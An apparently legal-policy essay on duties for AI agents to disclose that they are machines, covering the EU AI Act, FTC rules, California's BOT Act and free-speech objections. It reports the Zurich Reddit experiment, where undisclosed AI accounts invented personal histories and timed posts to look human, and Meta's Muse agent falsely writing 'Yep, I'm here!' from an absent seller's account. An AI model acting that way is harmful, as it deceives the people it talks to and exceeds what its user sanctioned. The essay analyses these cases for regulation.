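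The same test applies to dating apps. A man who reads an AI's suggested message, cuts a joke and sends the rest is still the person the woman is talking to. If he lets the agent chat on its own while he sleeps, she is interacting with an AI system and should be told so, even though the two conversations might be word for word the same.

### Naming the person behind the agent

Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with AI. The Commission also asks AI agents to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting", because people need to know who delegated authority to an agent and who is accountable for what it does. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) lists specific wording on agents among the clarifications and updates made since the May 2026 draft.

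This large addition combines AI-status disclosure with much of the purpose of the Endorsement Guides, since the headset maker's agent would have to introduce itself as an AI agent acting for the company that makes the headset. It may also be the part of the guidelines most open to challenge. A provider could argue before the Court of Justice that the provision Parliament and the Council wrote requires an agent to disclose that it is a machine, but not whom it acts for. That argument is closer to the text than the Commission's possible answer, which is that the transparency rules exist to reduce impersonation and deception, and that an agent that hides its principal can still deceive.

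A hobbyist who runs an agent in a forum where everyone uses a nickname may not want his legal name on its posts, and the Commission does not explain whether "an AI agent run by JetlagJoe" would be enough. If the point is accountability, it should be enough whenever the forum can trace the nickname to a person. Naming the principal also doesn't reveal payments from third parties, such as any commission JetlagJoe earns on headsets.

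A provider often can't know in advance whether its agent will meet people. An agent looking for a used joystick on a marketplace, for example, might contact a seller's account run by a teenager, a shop employee or another agent. The Commission wants providers to design and instruct agents to disclose that they are AI wherever they are "reasonably likely" to interact with a natural person, including one acting for a company. If the other party turns out to be an agent, the disclosure has only added one line of text. An agent should also identify itself to the person who gave it the task when it reaches key steps, such as asking for permission to buy.

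### Notices that count and notices that don't

The notice has to be clear and distinguishable, and given no later than the first interaction. Each new person is entitled to their own notice. When a fifth friend joins a chat in which the other four have already received the notice, the assistant has to give it again.

The Commission leaves the form to the provider, but it lists techniques that are insufficient when used alone:

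- a disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation
- a watermark or metadata that people can't perceive
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant"
- a general statement that "services on this website use AI"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"

Musical tones don't suffice on their own either, so an agent on a voice channel has to use words. Introducing the agent as "Emma from the sales team" would fail too. The FTC rejected disclosures on profile pages and behind "more" links in much the same way, though it was concerned with disclosing payment and the Commission with disclosing machines. JDI's small "v" inside a "C" would have failed under both.

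One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, and the Commission warns that people stop noticing banners when there are too many. It expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as conversations with children, financial or health advice, and relationships in which someone may become emotionally attached. A winter with Marta is an example of such a relationship. The Commission doesn't say how often reminders should appear, but New York requires them at least every three hours.

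The agent must also tell the truth when somebody asks what it is, and must disclose this unasked if the conversation suggests that the person is confused. The second duty could matter more, because people who have no doubts about an account are less likely to ask. They say things like "you must have loved flying back then", and an agent that can answer such a remark warmly can also notice that it assumes a human past.

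### How obvious is obvious

The main exception applies if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are interacting with AI. The Commission bases this person on the average consumer in consumer law. It wants to limit the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left", and places the burden of showing this on the provider. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for use against crime, which could include an AI agent that police use undercover.

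Providers have to consider everyone who can foreseeably come across the system, as well as the intended audience. A code-review chatbot that only professional developers can use qualifies for the exception, but a companion robot that closely resembles a real pet or a realistic human avatar in virtual reality does not. The Commission would not let a provider rely on the exception if the likely users include children, elderly people or people with disabilities who would find the machine harder to recognise. This position is stricter than the statutory wording, which uses the standard of a well-informed and observant person, and a court might soften it.

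The Commission also rejects the argument that everybody now expects bots in forums, which traders can still make under the older directive on unfair practices. People can know that chatbots and agents exist and still not recognise one when they meet it. As bots get better at imitating people, the exception covers fewer cases.

### A shopkeeper, an opponent and a score

Three cases from games show where the duty begins and ends.

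The easiest case is a shopkeeper voiced by a language model in a single-player game. The Commission treats such characters as exempt where the game makes it clear that no other person can take part and the AI is obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones. The exemption could lapse if an update lets players visit each other's villages, because a visitor and the shopkeeper may then be hard to tell apart in chat. The exemption also covers only the duty to disclose that the shopkeeper is a machine. If it sells capes for real money and makes false claims about how rare they are, consumer law still applies in full.

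Suppose an AI agent called "Lukas" joins human players in a team game, chats between rounds and plays at their level. The exception does not apply, because other people can take part in the game and Lukas is there because it resembles them. Lukas would have to disclose that it is a machine even if it never chatted, because interaction includes actions, such as a player attacking and Lukas dodging.

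A lobby notice that reads "some players may be bots" is probably too general, for the same reason as "services on this website use AI". The experiment by Dvorak and colleagues suggests that it would also be ineffective. A small "AI" beside the name Lukas, visible from the start of the match to the end, would be specific. Studios may object that players will see the label and hunt Lukas first. The Commission allows a notice that suits the setting and avoids needless disruption, so a studio may choose the label's design but may not leave it out.

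The AI Act's disclosure duty may not cover simpler game bots. The Act applies only to systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, and many game bots follow rules that a programmer wrote by hand. A child who mistook such a bot for a human opponent would have to rely on the directive on unfair commercial practices instead.

The third case is the bot that only posts a score, like those in Papaya's tournaments. Article 50(1) might not cover such bots, because two of its four elements may be missing. If a fixed formula chose the score, there was no AI system. If a trained model predicted which result would keep a customer paying, there probably was one, but it's doubtful that the customer interacted with it. A "liquidity" bot that filled an empty place in a tournament had nothing resembling a conversation with the customer. The "tailored" bots are closer, because setting a score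 around the customer's result is a sort of response. But nobody can address anybody through a list of results, so this is still very different from a genuine exchange.

Papaya's conduct led to a $719 million award in the United States, but it might not breach the EU's newest rule on undisclosed machines. The EU's older rules would still apply, since Papaya told customers that they were competing with other players. California's BOT Act might also apply, because it requires only an automated account, not AI, and Papaya had an evident interest in persuading people to pay entry fees. It is unclear whether a posted score "interacts" with a player under either the BOT Act or the new EU rule.

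### The headset and Marta under the EU rule

All three headset variants trigger the same duty under Article 50(1), whether or not the maker ordered the recommendation, anyone earned money from it, or the agent was told to pose as a customer. The hobbyist's agent, which no rule on endorsements or fake reviews covered, must be built to disclose what it is, and so must Marta. The Act exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes from the duties of a deployer (someone who uses an AI system under their own authority), but the provider's duty remains. It is unclear how this applies to a hobbyist who writes his own agent, since he may also be the provider.

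In some ways, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act protects users less than older consumer law does. It does not require a human shill who writes every word himself to disclose anything. It also does not stop an AI agent that has properly disclosed what it is and whom it represents from making false claims about a product, such as a headset's battery life. Only consumer law prohibits those claims.

The duty also does not clearly protect someone who only reads the thread. The newcomer who asked for advice was interacting with the agent, but a woman who finds the thread through a search engine six months later and buys the headset without posting was not. If the agent disclosed its nature only in a private message to the newcomer before answering him, the provider may have complied with Article 50(1) even though she sees no notice. The Endorsement Guides would protect her better, at least against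 the maker's agent, because they attach the duty to the recommendation and so to everyone who reads it. A label on each post would satisfy both Article 50(1) and the Guides.

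## Agents that persuade people without selling anything

Consumer law mostly did not cover the hobbyist's headset agent or Marta, because neither sold anything. Anyone who wants to change opinions rather than sell products can use the same gap, including campaigners, foreign governments and companies that lobby against a regulation. The best-documented case involves a university.

### Four months on r/changemyview

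On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that convince them, which creates a public record of who persuaded whom. This record was useful to a University of Zurich team that wanted to know how persuasive language models are outside the laboratory. The team described its experiment anonymously in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*

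From November 2024 to March 2025, the team's accounts commented on 1,061 posts and never disclosed that AI wrote the comments. A model first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, generated 16 candidate replies, and had another model choose the best in a knockout tournament. It then waited at least ten minutes before posting the winner, presumably to avoid looking automated. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

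| Condition | What the model had to work with | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalized | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as another model guessed them from the poster's last 100 posts and comments | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model trained further on comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
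| Human commenters, for comparison | | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The accounts therefore won deltas three to nearly seven times as often as people did. In the personalized condition, they outperformed about 99% of the forum's regular commenters. The guesses about each poster made little difference, though. If the 478 posts in the final analysis were split evenly between the conditions, the personalized replies earned only about two more deltas than the generic ones. Argyle et al. (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

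Some of the comments described invented personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces one by a supposed male survivor of statutory rape, who gives his age at the time and the woman's. Another account wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) quotes the prompt that the researchers planned to use, which forbade lying about "facts and real events" but allowed the model to invent a persona and past experiences. That distinction is hard to defend, because to a reader of the thread, whether the writer was raped at 15 is a matter of fact.

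### How it came out

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and told the members on 26 April 2025. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments from the experiment. Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team started with 34 accounts, but 21 were shadow-banned within two weeks, meaning they could still read the forum while nobody else saw their posts. The other 13 carried on, posting 10 to 15 times a day. This must be their combined total, since 1,700 comments over four months is about 14 a day. The whole forum gets around 7,000 comments a day.

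The researchers reported that no member said they suspected AI had written the comments. Reddit's filters evidently did better than the members, though the filters may have reacted to odd behavior by new accounts rather than to AI.

The team apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but defended the experiment. They argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so "an unaware setting was necessary". The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and complained to the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the lead researcher received a formal warning, but that the university described the risks as minimal and saw no reason to suppress the results.

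That position lasted a few days. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. A university spokeswoman then told Ho the researchers had decided not to publish. She also said the ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The committee now plans to consult online communities before it approves such studies.

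### How much the deltas prove

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. Willison points out that people allowed to invent a life story to suit their argument might also beat people who stick to the truth. The experiment can't separate the effect of inventing stories from the effect of using software. The software also posted the best of 16 drafts, while the human replies included some written in haste.

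The team dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had been deleted. If posters who changed their minds were more or less likely than others to delete their threads, the percentages are biased, and nobody can determine in which direction. Awarding a delta also takes little effort and can be a polite gesture, and the abstract reports no later check on what the posters believed.

The experiment's biggest gap for a disclosure duty is that the team never tested comments labelled as AI. It shows that undisclosed AI comments can win arguments in a real forum, but not how many of those arguments they would have lost if labelled. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of the upper limit on how persuasive an agent can be today.

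### The experiment under each rule

Consumer law doesn't apply, however offensive the personas were. The EU directive doesn't cover the team because it was not a trader, sold nothing and promoted no product. Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't apply for the same reason, and the FTC's authority over corporations is limited to those that operate for profit, which excludes a public university.

California's BOT Act does not seem to cover the study because one element is missing. The team wanted members to take the accounts for people and used the personas to deceive them about content, so a prosecutor would have had strong evidence of both forms of intent. But the Act also requires an attempt to encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. A thread about immigration may eventually affect how somebody votes, but the researchers were seeking deltas, which members award to comments that change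 their view. This defence would be much weaker for a campaign that ran the same software in local forums the week before an election.

The team's statement that it reviewed every comment is a doubtful defence. An operator might use it to argue that the comments were "the result of a person" under the BOT Act, or that people were the real participants in the conversation under Article 50(1). But the researchers also told the moderators that they had not written any of the comments. Someone who removes harmful drafts is filtering the software's comments, so the poster was still arguing with software.

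Article 50 of the EU AI Act did not yet apply in 2025. If someone repeated the experiment today with EU residents in the forum, two of its duties would be relevant. Article 50(1) would require the software to identify itself as AI to the posters it answered. Article 50(4) would require a deployer to label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission counts text as published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated readers can access it, and says that informing the public includes communicating opinions. A comment about immigration in an open forum seems to qualify. Because this duty applies to the text, it also protects people who read the thread months later without posting.

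Human review can lift the duty to label text only if somebody also takes editorial responsibility for the publication. The reviewer must at least check the facts, and the European Commission expects the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible to be public. The Zurich team checked for harm but allowed invented biographies and stayed anonymous, so it would not have qualified for this exception. Because the duty falls on deployers, a hobbyist could rely on the exemption for purely personal use.

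The AI Act's research exclusion would probably apply, in which case none of this would matter. It exempts AI systems, and their outputs, that are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The European Commission gives the example of researchers testing whether people can tell a speaking AI system from a human. They need not disclose the system, because doing so would give away the answer. The Zurich team could make the same argument. Its software ran on commercial models, but the exclusion applies to the system, which the team built itself for one study.

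The research exclusion is narrower for companies. If an agent serves any purpose besides research, the disclosure duties apply, so a headset maker can't avoid them by calling its forum agent a study of consumer behaviour if the agent also helps sell headsets. A separate exclusion covers testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't use it to try the agent on an unsuspecting forum first.

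Researchers also remain subject to ethical standards and data protection law. Data protection law could have been a problem for the personalized condition in the Zurich study, because the EU gives special protection to data about ethnicity and political opinions, and the software guessed both. But a data protection complaint would concern the profiling. The generic condition was almost as persuasive without profiling, and under today's rules it could probably go ahead with no notice.

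Only private rules had any effect, and they worked unevenly. Reddit's filters hid 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks. The other 13 broke Reddit's ban on misleading impersonation and the forum's ban on undisclosed AI for months, and lost access only after the researchers revealed the experiment.

### When officials count the answers

A debate on Reddit has no official result, but officials count the answers in a public consultation, so fake participants can do damage there without changing anybody's mind.

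From October to December 2023, the British government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) attributes 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to automated programs. Many were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses.

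In October 2026 Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of these responses in the journal *Tobacco Control*. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) summarizes it. The automated responses contained only ticked boxes. All but two of them answered just three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions. If officials had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose restricting disposable vapes. Of the responses they did count, 79.6% were in favour of the restrictions.

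Maani and Gilmore could not check the government's classification because the government withheld the technical data. They also could not establish who sent the responses, though they suspect a coordinated campaign. The Guardian described the senders as AI bots, but Maani and Gilmore do not, and a simple script can tick three boxes without AI.

No disclosure rule discussed so far would have helped. Nobody was selling anything, and the responses went to a consultation through a web form, so rules for elections and conversations did not apply either. The form did require respondents to state any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 declared some. The government disregarded their views when it set policy. The form did not ask about links to the vaping industry. Maani and Gilmore recommend explicit questions about conflicts of interest in future, though a script could falsely answer "no".

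Philip Morris used generative AI to solicit responses to a 2026 EU consultation on tobacco rules, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*. Posters in tobacco shops carried a code that led to an online tool, which asked a few multiple-choice questions and offered to write a first-person response that the user could send to the European Commission. The Dutch news organizations NOS and Pointer ran about 65,000 of the consultation's responses through AI-detection software. DutchNews puts the AI-written share at about 30%. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) gives 22,500 responses, or 35%, which is consistent with the total it reports. Detection software makes mistakes, and some people will have used their own chatbot instead of Philip Morris's tool.

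Philip Morris replied that the tool only made people's texts readable and that the campaign was a legitimate contribution to the debate. The company is partly right, because real people sent the texts. But only one of the eleven concerns users could choose from favoured stricter rules. The company's name appeared only in small print, and in at least 50 cases the tool added arguments against regulation that the user hadn't selected.

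Officials would have learned little from an AI label on these letters, since many sincere people now have software write theirs. They needed to know that a cigarette company had chosen the arguments. Article 50(1) would not have helped them either, because it was the user who dealt directly with the tool, and the officials received a text from a person.

Advertising law can apply to a campaign that a company describes as neutral information. In August 2026 the Dutch Advertising Code Committee rejected that description of a PMI campaign, as TabakNee's *Your Choice Campaign PMI is Prohibited Advertising* (2026) reports. The committee treated the campaign as advertising because it presented vapes and heated tobacco as "better" and "less harmful". Dutch law bans advertising for these products, but the committee could only recommend that PMI stop. Consumer law may also apply to a seller who lobbies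 the public by praising its own products, though it probably doesn't apply to a trade association that complains only about red tape.

### What a label does to an argument

Legislators could close the gap by requiring AI agents to disclose that they are AI whether or not anyone is selling anything, as California's AB 410 would have done. However, the best-known experiment suggests that disclosure often would not make AI less persuasive.

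For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels didn't significantly change this effect, even though 92% of the people who saw one believed it. They also didn't significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

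By contrast, early disclosure eliminated most of the bot's sales in the calls that Luo and colleagues studied, perhaps because customers who heard "I am a bot" could hang up before the pitch began. Survey participants read the message anyway. Buying also requires trust in whoever takes the money, whereas a reader can accept a good argument about student-athletes without trusting its author.

One limit of the experiment is that the researchers collected the data in 2024. Another is that the texts were deliberately factual and logical, as PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* notes, which may have protected them from the usual suspicion of AI. The label "expert AI model" was also rather flattering.

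Gallegos and colleagues tested arguments, whereas much of what the Zurich accounts posted was testimony, such as "I work at a domestic violence shelter." An AI label shows that such a claim is false, but an argument can be sound even if a machine wrote it. A label would therefore probably have made the Zurich posts lose more of their persuasiveness than the messages about student-athletes, although neither study tested this.

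The European Commission says that Article 50(1) should let people adjust their trust in what an AI system tells them. In the American experiment, people believed the label but made no such adjustment. That result should discourage anyone who wants labels to protect the public from AI persuasion, though it's unclear what the public needs protecting from when the message is true and well argued.

The duty has better justifications. It exposes personal experiences that an agent has invented. It also lets people decide whether they want to debate with software, a choice that the posters on r/changemyview never had. And it helps people judge apparent agreement, because they can see when twelve accounts that agree with one another are all labeled "AI". None of these benefits would show up in an experiment that measures how far one factual message moves opinions. Legislators who rely on these benefits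 should state them, because in the United States a law's purpose helps determine whether it is constitutional.

### The American free-speech objection

If California removed the sale-or-vote condition from the BOT Act, opponents would challenge the new law under the First Amendment. Their argument would run roughly like this:

1. People speak through the software they run. A man who sets up an agent to argue against a school tax is expressing his opinion, just as he would with a leaflet.

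2. Forcing a speaker to add a statement changes what he says. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about free or cheap state services that included abortion. It treated the notice as a regulation of content, which is presumptively unconstitutional, and held that the law probably violated the First Amendment.

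3. The easier test for commercial notices doesn't apply. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer who advertised "no legal fees" for losing clients without mentioning that they might still owe costs. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Someone who argues about school taxes for nothing offers no service.

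4. Speakers may remain anonymous. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and was fined $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature.

5. A rule for all bots covers too much and too little. It burdens accounts that post jokes or poems, and leaves human liars alone.

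Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo developed the case against broad bot laws in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). They accept that requiring a bot to disclose only that it is a bot doesn't censor its message or name the person behind it, but they worry that enforcing the rule could unmask people. If the state accuses an account of being an unlabelled bot, its owner may have to reveal who she is to prove that she writes the posts herself. They also warn that such laws create tools that companies and other governments could use for censorship, and argue that bots are a new medium whose harmless and inventive uses deserve protection.

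### How strong the objection is

The premise that running an agent is speech seems right for the man with the school tax, because he chose the message. It is weaker when the operator gave the agent only a vague goal and doesn't know what it will say. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech. But the company wasn't using the chatbot to argue for anything, so the ruling gives little support for denying that a political campaigner's use of an agent is speech.

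The comparison with *NIFLA* is easier to answer because the clinics in that case had to advertise services they opposed. An AI label requires speakers only to describe their own account, not to take a side on school taxes. The Court also objected to a separate notice for unlicensed clinics, partly because 29 words in as many as 13 languages could drown out the clinic's own message, which a two-letter "AI" label is unlikely to do.

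A better precedent for the state may be *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), which concerned professional fundraisers for charities. The Court applied a strict test, because asking for donations is not ordinary commercial speech, and struck down a rule that fundraisers must tell donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. But it added in a footnote that the state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. Like an AI label, that disclosure is a short statement of what the speaker is, rather than a longer one on a subject the state chose.

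A label need not reveal a name. JetlagJoe's agent could carry the word "AI" and still post under a nickname. In *McIntyre*, the Court reasoned that the name of an unknown private citizen adds little to a reader's ability to judge a leaflet, but knowing that an AI wrote a post can add a good deal, at least when the post claims personal experience. This doesn't answer Lamo and Calo's point about enforcement, because the woman accused of being a bot may have to reveal who she is to prove she is human. A court could examine her evidence in private, which would reduce the harm but not remove it, and some people would stop posting rather than go through that.

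The most serious objection to a blanket law is probably that it covers too much. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court reviewed the case of a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. It struck down the federal law against such claims and refused to treat lies as unprotected merely because they are lies. It was more willing to allow punishment for lies told to obtain money or some other benefit, which helps explain why a bot law tied to sales is easier to defend in court. The ruling also suggests that a state would do better to cover accounts that pass for people in spaces where members expect people, rather than every automated account on the internet.

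Two recent rulings on related laws fit this pattern. New York requires many sellers that set individual prices with customers' data to state, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation sued, and in October 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the case, holding that *Zauderer* applied and that the notice was factual. By contrast, California restricted deceptive AI content about elections and required a label on parody. A man who had made a parody of Kamala Harris's campaign advertising sued. The label had to be so large that it would have filled his screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025.

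An AI label in a shop's chat or on the headset maker's posts would therefore probably survive a legal challenge. A label on unpaid political argument is much less certain to survive, but a small one required by a narrow law has a reasonable chance.

The European Commission's further demand, that agents disclose whom they act for, would be harder to defend if an American state copied it. *Citizens United* (2010) supports requiring those who pay for election advertisements to identify themselves, so a state could require this of a campaign that buys advertising delivered by software. A private citizen with an opinion about school taxes is in Margaret McIntyre's position. The state might be able to make JetlagJoe label his agent, but it could hardly make him put his name on its posts.

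## Who is answerable when an agent hides what it is

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, an AI agent Meta had launched in the United States that month, deal with the buyers. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes software that can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and mentions selling a car for more money among the benefits. Within a day Muse had accepted a buyer's offer, given him Robb's address and agreed to a pickup. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that when the buyer turned up late at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb wasn't there and didn't know about the sale. The buyer, who had driven for half an hour, left without the keyboard (Shelton, *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*).

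Sood (2026) pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that at first nobody outside Meta could tell whether Muse, Meta's agent, had exceeded its permissions. Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) gave a fuller account. Robb, the seller, had given Muse his building's address as the pickup point and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. He expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer, and learned only afterwards that his permission covered a reply template containing the address. Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb said Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

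The buyer had good reason to think that Robb was writing to him, and Robb didn't know that he had sold anything. Muse hid only that a machine was writing. Unlike the maker's headset agent, it didn't hide its principal, because the keyboard and the account were Robb's.

All of this happened in Canada, so applying American or European law to it is hypothetical. A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), did address whether a company can blame its chatbot. A passenger had relied on the airline's chatbot, which was wrong about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that and awarded the passenger about C$812. If software can't be answerable for a message, the candidates in Robb's case are Robb and Meta, which both built the agent and runs the marketplace.

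### What the seller owed the buyer

Robb probably owed the buyer nothing under consumer law. The EU directive covers traders, and the EU Court of Justice has been slow to classify private sellers as traders. In *Kamenova* (2018), it held that eight listings on a Bulgarian classified-ads site did not by themselves make a woman a trader. National courts must consider all the circumstances, including whether the seller operates in an organized way, for profit, and with expertise that buyers lack. Robb's job makes his status slightly less clear than most people's. A reviewer who regularly sold the samples that manufacturers sent him would look much more like a trader than someone clearing his desk. In the United States, the FTC would be very unlikely to open a case over one used keyboard.

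California's BOT Act also fits this case badly, because it defines a bot as an account. Robb had an ordinary Facebook account, and Muse wrote only the messages about the keyboard. A prosecutor might ask the court to consider only that conversation, in which Muse did most or all of the talking, but the definition hardly supports that reading. The Act also requires intent to mislead. Robb wanted to avoid some bargaining, and he cannot have meant to deceive anyone about a pickup he didn't know about.

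AB 410, the failed California bill, would have reversed this result, because it covered applications as well as accounts and did not require intent. Muse would have counted as a bot, and Robb would have been liable for its failure to disclose what it was. That seems harsh, because although Robb could have told Muse to introduce itself, Meta was in a much better position to make it do so for everyone.

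Ordinary contract law is stricter on the seller. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract for its user even if no person reviewed the terms. If Robb were in Ohio, he might therefore have owed the buyer a keyboard at what Shelton calls a bad price. The buyer might also have claimed for the wasted trip, though he lost about an hour driving. He set out because Muse had agreed to a pickup, and the false message that somebody was home came only after he arrived. Disclosure might have spared him the drive, since a buyer who knew that software was answering could have asked for Robb's confirmation first.

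### What Meta owed as the maker of Muse

If the sale had taken place in the EU, Meta would have breached Article 50(1) unless Muse identified itself as an AI somewhere that the reports don't mention. The European Commission lists negotiating among the tasks in which an agent must tell the people it interacts with that it is an AI. The exception for obvious cases would not apply, because the buyer saw a man's account. Meta could not rely on human review either, because a standing permission is meant to remove the need to review messages.

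The Commission also says that when people and software take turns in a conversation, disclosure must accompany the specific outputs that are AI-generated. If Robb had typed two replies himself and Muse had written the other eight, only Muse's eight would have needed a notice.

There seems to be no technical obstacle to labelling Muse's messages as AI-generated. According to Meta (2025), AI replies in chats with businesses carry the label "generated by AI". A second agent, which Meta calls the Sentinel, must approve everything Muse does before it reaches the internet, so Meta could add a short label at that step. In its launch statement, Meta promised Muse's users approval requests and a full record of the agent's actions, but it promised nothing to the people Muse writes to.

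Meta's best defence in Europe would be that it doesn't offer Muse there. The AI Act covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, but the Commission makes an allowance for incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorized use of a system that its provider doesn't offer in the EU. If a seller in Lisbon obtained Muse against Meta's terms, that use might qualify. If a seller in Boston used it to deal with buyers in Dublin, that probably wouldn't, because Meta built Muse to negotiate sales and can foresee that some buyers live abroad.

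Article 50(1) doesn't protect Robb himself, because he knew Muse was an AI agent and the rule doesn't require an agent to check with its user before it closes a deal.

In American law the reverse is true, and Robb's complaint is the easier one to bring. Meta told the public that Muse asks its user before it takes "sensitive actions", such as sending emails and making purchases. A reasonable user could think that inviting a stranger to his home at night is at least as sensitive as sending an email. Meta would answer that Robb pressed "Allow Always". But Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that executives knew people approve requests reflexively when they see too many, and designed Muse to go ahead with lower-risk tasks that its user had already authorized. That is a sensible reason to show fewer prompts, but it also suggests that Meta could foresee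 users granting a broad permission without thinking it through.

On the buyer's behalf, the FTC would have to argue that Meta misleads people on its own marketplace by letting software write as the seller, and that this matters to buyers. Meta has made no express false claim that supports this argument, so the FTC would have to rely on what Marketplace users assume. Those assumptions may be changing, since Meta announced in March 2026 that sellers could have its AI respond to buyers' inquiries (Meta, 2026). Marketplace gets more than 3.5 million new listings a day in the United States and Canada alone.

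### What Meta owed as the host

An American platform that hosts someone else's deception usually has a complete defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information is a content provider. If Robb had used another company's agent, Meta would only have carried its messages, and the buyer would have had no claim against Meta over their content.

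Two dating-site cases show how much a site's liability depends on who wrote the message. JDI Dating created its own fake profiles, called Virtual Cupids, and settled the case against it. In its 2019 lawsuit against Match Group, the FTC alleged that Match.com told non-subscribers about admirers whose accounts it had already flagged as likely fraud. Outside scammers ran those accounts, and in 2022 a federal judge in Texas dismissed that part of the case under Section 230. Members who paid to read a fake admirer's message were equally deceived on both sites.

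Muse doesn't fit the Match pattern, because Meta built it. The leading case on shared authorship is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which a site for finding flatmates required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. The Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the site had helped to develop the answers and so was not immune from liability for them, but that it was immune for what users typed into an open comment box. In the Muse conversation, Robb supplied the address but not the sentence "Yep, I'm here!" If Meta's software composed that sentence, Meta is, by the same reasoning, at least partly responsible for it.

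Meta could reply that Muse is a tool like a word processor, and that its user is the author of whatever it produces. This argument works well when someone dictates a message and the software tidies it up, but badly when the software adds a sentence that the user didn't request, didn't see and would have known to be false. During the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond sorting other people's content and so falls outside Section 230. His remark isn't binding, but it closely follows the wording of the statute.

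If Meta lost the immunity, the buyer's case could proceed, but to hold Meta liable he would still have to show that it had broken some law.

European law has a milder version of the same division. The AI Act places no duty on a host that merely transmits AI-generated content. The Commission "strongly" encourages hosts to preserve other companies' labels and to help people detect AI content, but leaves hosts' legal duties to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The lack of a duty under the AI Act helps a forum owner who has never heard of the headset agent, but not a host that also supplies the agent, because a company with several roles owes the duties of each.

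### A chain of companies behind one post

Robb's case involved only two parties who could be liable, but a commercial campaign may involve five. For example, a headset maker might hire a marketing agency that rents an AI agent from a software company, which built the agent on another firm's model. The agent then posts in the flight simulator forum, posing as a satisfied customer.

| | FTC's Endorsement Guides | Article 50(1) of the AI Act |
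|---|---|---|
| Headset maker | Liable for the hidden connection and for false claims, even if the agency arranged everything | No duty if it leaves the use of AI to the agency |
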